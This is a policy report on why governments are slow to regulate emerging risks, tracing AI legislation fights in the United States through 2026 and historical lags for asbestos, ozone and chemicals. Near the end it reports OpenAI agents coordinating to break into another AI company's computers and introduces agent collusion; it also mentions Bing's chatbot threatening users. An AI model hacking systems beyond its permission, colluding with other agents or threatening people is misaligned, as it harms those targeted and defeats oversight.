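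The political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to study why some cities had not acted on air pollution, although critics had argued that nobody can study an event that didn't happen. *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago, where several companies had plants, passed an air pollution law in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had rarely needed to argue against controls, because local politicians expected it to object and avoided the subject. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people in Gary may also have worried more about their jobs.

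Federal documents rarely mention multi-agent risk, and it is similarly hard to tell why. Someone may have kept the subject out, but it is at least as likely that few people had raised it with officials.

Deliberate obstruction leaves more evidence. In *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross ranked opponents' tactics by the effort they take. The easiest is to ignore a complaint or deny that there is a problem. If that fails, opponents may attack the people complaining, or placate them with a committee that has little power. Threats and lawsuits take more effort, so they usually come later. British officials used a low-effort tactic in the 1970s when they embargoed studies showing that their partial ban on farm antibiotics had not reduced resistance.

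Legislative leaders also have formal control over what comes to a vote, so a bill with supporters in both parties can wait indefinitely without anyone having to vote against it. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

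Leaders can also choose who takes part in a discussion. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of private meetings on AI for senators. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls this a "consequential mistake". Senators may ask franker questions in private, but outsiders can't easily find out which risks came up or who dismissed them.

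### Demands for more proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for "evidence-based" regulation can stop governments from getting evidence. They value evidence but object to requiring a great deal of it before governments pass any rule. They say that in past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change, companies promoted research that cast doubt on a danger and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait.

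Opponents of action on tobacco, global warming and AI have used similar language. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill said that current evidence did not justify its precautions.

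Similar wording doesn't make the arguments equally bad. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, whereas the California bill was meant to prevent disasters that had not yet happened. Someone who sincerely doubted a risk would also use much the same words as someone paid to dispute it.

Casper and colleagues also argue that, whatever people's motives, the existing evidence under-represents some risks. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

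Much AI research also comes from companies that new rules would affect, or from academics those companies have funded. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), a prominent call for high standards of proof, had seventeen authors. Casper and colleagues point out that five had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules, because registering models, auditing them and reporting incidents would supply the missing information. They list 15 such measures. By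 their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and five in part, while the United States had only one, a government AI institute.

People who want stronger evidence before governments act reply that guesswork produces bad rules. The seventeen authors wrote that policies requiring a heavy commitment from government should be based on well-established risks. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should first find out how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because nobody has past data to check them against. If such an estimate is wrong, a rule based on it may force companies to spend years guarding against the wrong danger.

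The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The 2024 article also favoured a model registry and incident reporting, but it did not specify what role regulators should have. The main disagreement is therefore over whether the law should compel companies to provide information.

Casper and colleagues call the extra paperwork from registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a company that spends billions of dollars on its models. An independent audit costs more, and companies fear that their reports will be used to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues concede that this could happen, but reply that lawmakers would then be acting on evidence, as the companies had asked.

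### How often alarms turn out to be false

Tobacco and global warming both turned out to be dangerous, so they can't show how often governments act on a false alarm. For a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner drew on publications and interviews to collect 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated a danger that, on present knowledge, was minor or did not exist.

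Only four of the 88 cases passed this test: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the reaction to a fungal disease of maize. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no government had regulated it.

A false alarm can do serious harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Doctors later linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

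Hansen and Tickner classified four of 88 cases as false alarms, about 5 percent, but this doesn't measure how often warnings in general prove false, because they started from cases that critics had chosen to complain about. They did not count warnings that governments ignored and everyone later forgot, which probably include many of the mistaken ones. They also did not count cases that scientists still dispute as false, though some may turn out to be. The classification required judgement, and the agency's report was making a case for precaution. The review is good evidence that critics' lists of overreactions contain many mistakes, but an official can't use it to estimate how likely a new warning is to be right.

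### Competition for attention

Even a well-supported warning has to compete with other problems, which may include other AI risks. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI was already doing harm. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this concern through three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results.

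Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various AI risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophic danger made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as biased decisions and job losses. Overall, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

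These results are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction makes people worry less about other dangers. But the participants read only a few headlines rather than following the news for months, and none were officials. Committees also have limited time, so time spent on one bill is unavailable for another, even if members worry about both dangers.

In 2026, for example, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess. He said he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

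Strong public concern does not determine which AI risk gets priority. In exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

Advocates can deal with this competition by proposing measures that officials want for other reasons. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, gives the example of preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on essential services. A government with no interest in extreme risks could still want to do this, and doing so would help it spot signs of worse dangers. Whittlestone warns advocates not to pretend that a safety measure serves some other goal. She also advises them to draft rules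 that have no chance now, so they are ready when interest returns, much as nuclear experts did before Chernobyl.

### Rivalry with China

Many American politicians worry that regulating AI would help China. In November 2025, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution on preserving America's lead in AI. In his office's statement, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), Coons warned that if America lost its lead, China could improve its weapons and launch more cyberattacks on American industry. On this view, a rule that slows only American companies could make the world more dangerous even if it makes their products safer. President Trump has used the same argument against state AI laws.

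The argument is stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a safety plan takes a large developer a little staff time, whereas a rule that lets a government block a model's release could delay it for months. China also has binding rules. Casper and colleagues found that by February 2025 it required developers to register certain systems and label AI-generated content, neither of which the United States required nationally. These rules show that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive, but they largely control what people see, so they offer little evidence of how rules against catastrophe would affect competitiveness.

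Some politicians want to compete and regulate at the same time. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants the United States to race China but regulate the most advanced models much as it does nuclear weapons and aircraft (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Rivalry can also be a reason to seek an international rule, which is partly why DuPont came to support a worldwide limit on CFCs. But it is much harder for two governments that distrust each other to agree on how to check compliance with such a limit than for a company to lobby for one.

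### Industry lobbying

AI companies have been active on both sides of the American debate. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

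Legislators have good reason to listen to these companies, which know their systems better than anyone in government and can point out rules that would not work. But legislators also have reason to be suspicious, because the companies have a financial interest in weak rules, though a large company may welcome a costly requirement that its smaller competitors can't afford.

Lobbying's effect on policy is hard to judge. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other, and on most of the issues policy did not change. Blocking a change is much easier than making one, so lobbying should help companies most when they are resisting a new rule. It should help them less once a state has passed an AI law, because companies that dislike the law then have to seek a change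 themselves.

### Changing venue when one is blocked

Advocates who fail in one institution can take their issue to another with authority over it, a move political scientists call changing venue. Supporters of AI regulation turned to the states because Congress had not passed a general law on the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Their first major attempt failed in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that some members of Congress had opposed. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disaster and allowed the state to sue developers over serious harm. Newsom objected that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

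Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report on frontier AI recommended greater transparency and a system for reporting incidents. That September he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York enacted a similar law in December. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill in 2026 that added independent audits. All three consist mostly of what Casper and colleagues would call process rules, which may explain why they succeeded where SB 1047 did not.

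Opponents of state regulation also changed venues, turning to Congress and the president because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one.

| Date | Venue | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Annual defence bill | Another attempt to block state AI laws | Congress left it out |
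| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits against states and restrictions on some federal grants | No sign of either by mid-June 2026 |
| June 2026 | House discussion draft | Three-year override of state laws on developing AI models | The sponsors rewrote it |
| July 2026 | House bill | Override limited to catastrophic risk | Not enacted by early December |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiations | Override combined with new federal powers | No text published by mid-September |

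Supporters of the 2025 moratorium attached it to a budget bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass, but only one senator voted to keep it. In September 2025 Cruz made preventing "burdensome" state rules part of a wider AI plan, as Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported. Two months later, in a letter to Democratic colleagues, Senator Markey's office (2025) accused technology companies of trying to "sneak" an override into the defence bill. Trump supported that attempt and, after it failed, signed his executive order. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much states fear losing federal money.

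The 2026 proposals offered something in return for overriding state AI laws. The June draft, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use, for three years. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for handling any "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

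Supporters of an override argue that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty. Representative Trahan's office (2026) added that state attorneys general could help enforce it, so the public would not depend on a single federal agency. Another reason for a federal law, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, is that without one, officials surprised by a dangerous model may improvise with powers never meant for AI and give the company no fair hearing.

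Opponents accept federal rules as a minimum but want states to remain free to go further. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the override would be a "generational mistake", because states have often acted on technology when Congress did not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* emphasises that states can also try different rules and learn from the results. Carson's group ran advertisements against the override in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described opposition from progressives there.

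The sponsors gave way on part of this. Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, requires audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. It overrides state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers, and leaves state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection alone. That persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to endorse the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the override. It also complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

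In the Senate negotiations, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe and letting the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in court. According to Stan, they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

Combining safety duties with an override gives each side a reason to compromise, but it can also delay rules that both sides might otherwise accept. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of the override.

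### The position in December 2026

Congress has neither overridden state AI laws nor passed a general law on frontier AI, so the state laws remain in place. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and AI has become an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, has promised to advance bipartisan AI bills and set up a joint committee. He also wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

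Van Hollen's plan was a reply to Hickenlooper, who had asked both candidates for a plan they could start on their first day. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) also proposed a Senate select committee on AI and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. A new committee would give advocates another place to make their case, and its chair would have a reason to keep the subject on the agenda. But committees that already handle technology may not want to give up their authority.

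Trump could still veto any bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light rules. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Even if all 56 voted together, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes, and eleven to override a veto, which takes 67.

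## How long the delays last

Congress has been arguing about rules for frontier AI since about 2023, which is not long compared with the delays over earlier risks. In six well-documented cases, governments usually gave the risk some attention within a year of the first credible warning, and the median time from that warning to a first binding rule was 5.5 years. The median depends heavily on which dates we choose. It falls to 3 years if we date the warning about asbestos to 1930 instead of 1898, and it rises to 25.5 years if we measure to the first rules that covered more of the danger.

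### Asbestos from 1898 to the bans

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects the histories of 14 hazards, including radiation, CFCs and antibiotics in animal feed. The agency asked each chapter's authors when the first credible scientific warning appeared and when governments acted. The concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, describes the gap between warning and action in many of the cases as "certainly many years or decades, and in some cases over a century", but gives no average.

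Asbestos, a fire-resistant fibrous mineral, had one of the longest delays. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the same volume, starts with Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. She warned in her report for 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found its particles sharp and jagged.

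In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who had worked with asbestos for about 14 years. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people who had worked in the room where he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but he added that factories were by then doing more to control the dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

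By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government did not carry out a proper health study until the end of the 1920s. Its inspectors found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of the 363 workers they examined and in 66 percent of those employed for 20 years or more. They probably undercounted, because they did not examine workers who had already left due to ill health. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust.

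Those rules applied only to parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect the builders and insulation workers who used the product. Inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Meanwhile, the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported in 1955 that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that a few months' exposure can cause. Britain tightened its rules in 1969 and several times in the 1980s, and a ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999.

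Gee and Greenberg blame part of the delay on the 10 to 40 years these diseases take to appear. By the time doctors could measure the harm from one level of dust, factories had usually reduced the dust, so officials could always say that current conditions were probably safe. Murray made this argument in 1906, and others repeated it for decades.

Healthy pensioners also made asbestos seem safer than it was. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers told him about retired colleagues who still came to the annual party after 20 or 30 years in the factory, but these examples left out the colleagues who had died.

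A study for Greenpeace in the Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The 1965 date is reasonable because most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma by 1964.

Gee and Greenberg were not neutral observers, since Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, but their view of the early years is common. Peter Bartrip's article on the 1931 rules, *Too little too late*, notes broad agreement among scholars that regulation came long after people understood the hazards.

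### Six cases compared

The table uses the definitions of agenda lag and rule lag from the start of this report and covers one country per case. The last two columns are differences between calendar years. Where the first rule was narrow, a "broader rule" is a later one that covered more of the danger.

| Case | First credible warning | Agenda lag | Years to first binding rule | Years to broader rule |
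|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion, United States | 1974 | 6 months | 4 (spray cans, 1978) | 13 (Montreal Protocol, 1987) |
| Antimicrobial resistance, Britain | 1945 | Just over 1 year | 2 (penicillin sales, 1947) | 26 (animal feed, 1971) |
| Cybersecurity, United States | 1967 | 6 months | 7 (federal records, 1974) | 59 so far (general duty to report attacks) |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | 1974 | 3 months | 2 (laboratories with NIH funding, 1976) | 2 (same guidelines) |
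| Asteroid impacts, United States | 1980 | 1 year | 25 (survey law, 2005) | 25 (same law) |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | None | 33 (factory dust, 1931) | 101 (ban, 1999) |

The median agenda lag is about six months. Asbestos has no agenda lag because Deane worked for the government, so her warning was also the first official report. If we count to the 1906 inquiry instead, the asbestos lag is eight years, but the median rises only to about nine months.

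This speed may not carry over to other risks, because several of these experts already had access to officials. Deane was an inspector, Ware's employer did much of its work for the Pentagon, and Berg's group addressed its request to the agency that funded research like its own. Experts on autonomous weapons lacked such access and waited at least three years for official attention.

The six lags before the first binding rule are 2, 2, 4, 7, 25 and 33 years. The median is 5.5 years. The two longest lags, for asteroids and asbestos, raise the average to about 12 years. The next table shows how the median changes with other defensible dates.

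| Dates used | Median years to a rule |
|---|---|
| First rule, with all warnings dated as above | 5.5 |
| First rule, with asbestos counted from the health study of 1930 | 3 |
| First rule, with antimicrobial resistance counted from 1939 | 7.5 |
| Broader rule, with all warnings dated as above | 25.5 |
| Broader rule, with antimicrobial resistance counted from 1960 and asbestos from 1964 | 19 |

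There is a case for each of these start dates. Doctors had seen bacteria resist drugs before the Second World War, so by 1939 at the latest. British laboratories produced data on resistance on farms in 1960. There is some doubt even about CFCs, whose starting point seems obvious. In its preface to the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency dates the warning to 1974 but adds that some people may think scientists missed important clues before then.

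Sources also give different end dates. The agency's introduction dates the American ban on CFC sprays to 1977, while a chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates it to 1978. A one-year difference is small for a lag of 26 years, but it would be a quarter of the American lag on ozone.

The length of the delay depends most on which rule is counted. Governments often passed something narrow quite early, such as a limit on penicillin sales, and then took decades to deal with more of the problem. Someone could therefore quote 3 years or 25 from these six cases, depending on whether they wanted to show that governments act quickly or slowly. The order of events is more reliable than either number, since official attention came before the first binding rule in all six cases, usually long before.

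### Studies that time many chemicals

Six cases are too few for a reliable median, but larger samples exist. The largest comes from the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, which timed 1,109 chemical dossiers under the two main European Union laws on chemicals. A dossier is the file that follows a substance through official assessment.

The European Environmental Bureau's *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe* divides the process into three steps. Officials identify the hazard, discuss what to do about it, and then adopt controls. The second step takes a median of 1 year and 8 months. The third takes 5 years and 7 months if the EU restricts the chemical. It takes 9 years and 3 months if the EU phases it out, except for uses that it specifically authorises. Adding these gives

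restriction: 1 year 8 months + 5 years 7 months = 7 years 3 months

phase-out: 1 year 8 months + 9 years 3 months = 10 years 11 months.

The EEB summarised this as "around a decade", but it left out the first step because officials don't record how long that takes. Another study estimated that step at 12 years. Including it gives totals of 19 years and 3 months for a restriction and 22 years and 11 months for a phase-out, according to a summary by the Food Packaging Forum. The delay is therefore about a decade from when officials confirm a hazard, or about two decades from when they begin to suspect it.

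Both totals are rough. Adding the medians for each step does not generally give the median for the whole process, because a chemical that moves slowly through one step may move quickly through the next. The EEB was also campaigning for faster decisions. Some of the process was speeding up when the EEB published its review in 2022. The European Chemicals Agency finished 1,900 assessments in 2021, 30 percent more than in 2020.

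The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* has since confirmed one of the bottlenecks, finding that the European Commission took 14.5 months on average to draft decisions that were due within three. Companies that apply on time can keep using the chemical while they wait, so delays can prolong its use. In 2022 the Commission launched a plan to speed up restrictions on 22 substances and groups of substances, but environmental groups found it well behind schedule four years later, according to Euro Weekly News' *Spain could feel impact as EU's largest toxic chemicals crackdown falls behind* (2026).

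A 2014 study by Rolf Halden, an environmental scientist at Arizona State University, measured a different interval more precisely. Halden tracked 12 contaminants, including the pesticide DDT and microplastics, through about 143,000 research papers. Harth (2014) reports in *New study charts the fate of chemicals affecting health and the environment* that concern about a chemical peaked an average of 14.1 years, plus or minus 3.6, after its "emergence from obscurity". Interest then took about as long to subside.

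Halden measured concern by the number of publications, so the 14 years end when publications about a chemical peak, whether or not a government has acted. The journal version, *Epistemology of contaminants of emerging concern and literature meta-analysis* (2015), reports a correlation between publishing and American regulatory action for several of the 12 chemicals. But regulation can reduce research on a chemical as well as follow it, and a correlation for only some of the chemicals is little evidence of how long the delay lasts.

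Choosing a starting point is difficult here as well. A table of first publications in Halden (2014), in *Characteristics and Meta Data of Specific Contaminants of Emerging Concern*, includes an 1882 paper on perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, but the first biological study of perchlorate dates from 1967. Halden avoided this problem by starting when publications began to climb, which suits a study of research trends but can miss a lone early warning like Deane's.

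Halden also used the pattern to predict that concern about microplastics would peak in 2022. Research on microplastics kept growing after that year, so the pattern does not reliably predict even publication trends.

A study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and its partners explains why the first public warning may itself come late. *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2026) sets out a theory of who studies which substances and when. It illustrates the theory with asbestos and with PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. It does not measure the delays across a sample of chemicals.

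Companies usually study a chemical first, because they need safety data to sell it and protect themselves from lawsuits. Academics tend to study it later, once a hazard is interesting enough to attract funding. Companies that made PFAS had internal evidence of harm to animals and workers in the 1960s and 1970s, but independent research expanded only after lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny in the early 2000s. The rule lags in the table above start with the first *public* warning, so they leave out those decades of private knowledge. AI could have the same problem, because developers test their own models before outsiders can.

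Coria and colleagues also point out that some chemicals attract neither group. Inventories around the world list roughly 350,000 chemicals and mixtures, and independent researchers have measured fewer than 20,000 of them in the environment. Nobody can warn about a chemical that nobody has examined, so there is no lag to measure, even if the chemical is dangerous.

### The cases missing from the count

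Researchers who study past risks see only some of the cases, as did the workers who judged asbestos by the pensioners' party. Famous cases, such as the nuclear accidents, are over-represented, and historians have written little about risks that officials never took up and whose harm stayed hidden.

The European Environment Agency chose its 14 cases from well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood. Governments had once considered all of them harmless at the exposures then common. The editors also looked for cases where precautions had proved unnecessary, but found none they thought strong enough to include. The collection is therefore good evidence that long delays happen and can be disastrous, but it can't show how long governments usually take to respond to a warning.

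This bias can work in either direction. A collection of disasters will probably make governments look slower than they are, because a quick response might have prevented the disaster, while a collection of successful treaties will make them look faster. The six cases above include some of each, but nobody chose them at random, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

Leaving out risks that are still unregulated more predictably makes delays look shorter than they are. Suppose experts warned about seven risks, and governments regulated four of them after 2, 4, 6 and 10 years. The other three are still unregulated after 20, 25 and 30 years.

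median of the four finished cases: (4 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5 years

median of all seven cases: 10 years.

Leaving out the cases still waiting for a rule halves the median delay. We can calculate the median for all seven cases, even though three of the delays haven't ended, because all three have already lasted more than 10 years. We can't yet calculate the average for all seven, but it is at least 13.9 years, compared with 5.5 for the finished cases, and that minimum will keep rising until the last rule arrives.

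Many risks that experts have identified still have no rule. The European Environmental Bureau found that decisions were on hold for 45 percent of 192 dossiers for which the European Chemicals Agency had recommended controls, in one case for 13 years. Autonomous weapons still have no treaty after 19 years. Adding them to the six cases raises the median time to a first rule from 5.5 to 7 years, although a treaty is harder to achieve than a national rule.

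This bias is strongest for recent risks. If experts first described a risk in 2017 and a government regulated it by 2026, its rule lag is at most nine years. A list of AI risks that governments have already regulated will therefore contain only short lags, however slow governments turn out to be.

Statisticians handle unfinished cases with survival analysis, which counts each case as waiting until the last date anyone checked. To use it, researchers would first need a list of warnings compiled in advance. The 24 risks in the MIT studies could serve as that list if someone revisits them in ten or twenty years.

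### Companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes

Two harms from AI have already led to binding rules in the United States. Companion chatbots are AI systems designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida, alleging that its chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

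New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025, and it took effect that November, about 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit. It requires operators to respond to signs that a user may be suicidal and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California passed a similar law in October 2025, with extra protections for children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026.

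Counting from the lawsuit, rather than from an expert warning, gives a rule lag of 13 months. That is too short, because specialists were discussing the dangers of companion apps well before the lawsuit. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how people had become emotionally involved with ELIZA, a simple chatbot he had written a decade earlier. Counting from that book gives a lag of 49 years, which seems too long, since hardly anyone could use a convincing chatbot for most of that time. The lag is probably a few years.

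Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show a real person naked or having sex. They came to public attention in December 2017, when the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. A senator introduced a bill on malicious deepfakes a year later, and a House committee held a hearing in June 2019. A Virginia law against sharing sexual deepfakes took effect in July 2019. Congress did not pass a comparable law until 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. The act also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

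For deepfakes, the agenda lag was about one year. The rule lag was under two years in Virginia and more than seven years nationally.

In both cases, legislators could meet people who had been harmed. Garcia testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, and teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the Take It Down Act. Victims of asbestos were harder to identify, because doctors could confuse their illness with tuberculosis or blame smoking. A catastrophe that a future AI system might cause has no victims yet who could testify.

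Existing law also helped shorten the delays. Garcia could sue without waiting for new legislation because courts already heard claims over dangerous products and wrongful deaths. Her lawsuit put the company's design choices on the public record and gave legislators a specific failure to correct. Virginia had banned sharing real intimate images without consent in 2014, so in 2019 it only had to extend the ban to fake ones.

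The deepfake case suggests that victims alone are not enough to produce quick rules. Virginia and Congress responded to the same kind of victim, but Congress, which had no criminal law on intimate images to amend, took more than five years longer. Other differences may also explain the delay. Congress is usually slower than a state legislature, and the duty to remove images raised free speech objections that Virginia's law largely avoided. Both subjects also involved the protection of children, which both parties support. These cases give good reason to expect quick rules where the harm is visible and personal, but they offer little guidance on risks without victims whom legislators can name.

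### Legislation and the pace of AI releases

Even after a legislator has written a bill, it takes time to become law. The Take It Down Act took 11 months. Hung and colleagues report that several of the federal AI documents in their sample took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days after GPT-5. At that pace, a developer would release at least six more versions in 664 days.

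The 664-day maximum is weak evidence about how long it takes to regulate a danger, because it comes from the research fellowship in the flood-forecasting act. The next two longest delays, 445 and 435 days, concerned training for government buyers and changes to systems for fighting human trafficking. Many bills never become law, and this figure also leaves out proposals that are still waiting. The count starts from the bill, which may come years after the warning.

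A new model version, such as the modest GPT-5.1 update, does not necessarily make a rule obsolete. The pace of releases matters more for evidence of harm. The European Environment Agency observes in the second volume of its collection that technology has often changed by the time researchers confirm that it does harm, which leads people to assume that the current version is safe. This happened with asbestos over decades, as factories reduced their dust, and it could happen with AI within a year. A research team might spend eight months showing that a chatbot encourages self-harm, and the developer might then reply that it has already replaced the model.

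Legislators can avoid part of this problem by regulating the product instead of a particular model. California's law on companion chatbots applies whichever model the operator uses, so a company can't escape it by releasing a new version.

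## How failures among interacting AI agents reached Congress

A companion chatbot or a deepfake app can do harm by itself, so legislators know which product to regulate. Responsibility is harder to assign when several AI systems cause harm together, because each one may have passed its own tests. Only nine of 684 federal documents had mentioned this multi-agent risk by January 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another AI company after finding a way to share what they had learned. Within three months, members of Congress had announced several bills on AI agents and held a hearing about the breach. They mostly asked how to stop AI systems from hacking and who should pay when they do, and much less about how the agents had come to work together.

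### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching websites, running software and sending messages, with little human supervision. In February 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. They divided failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

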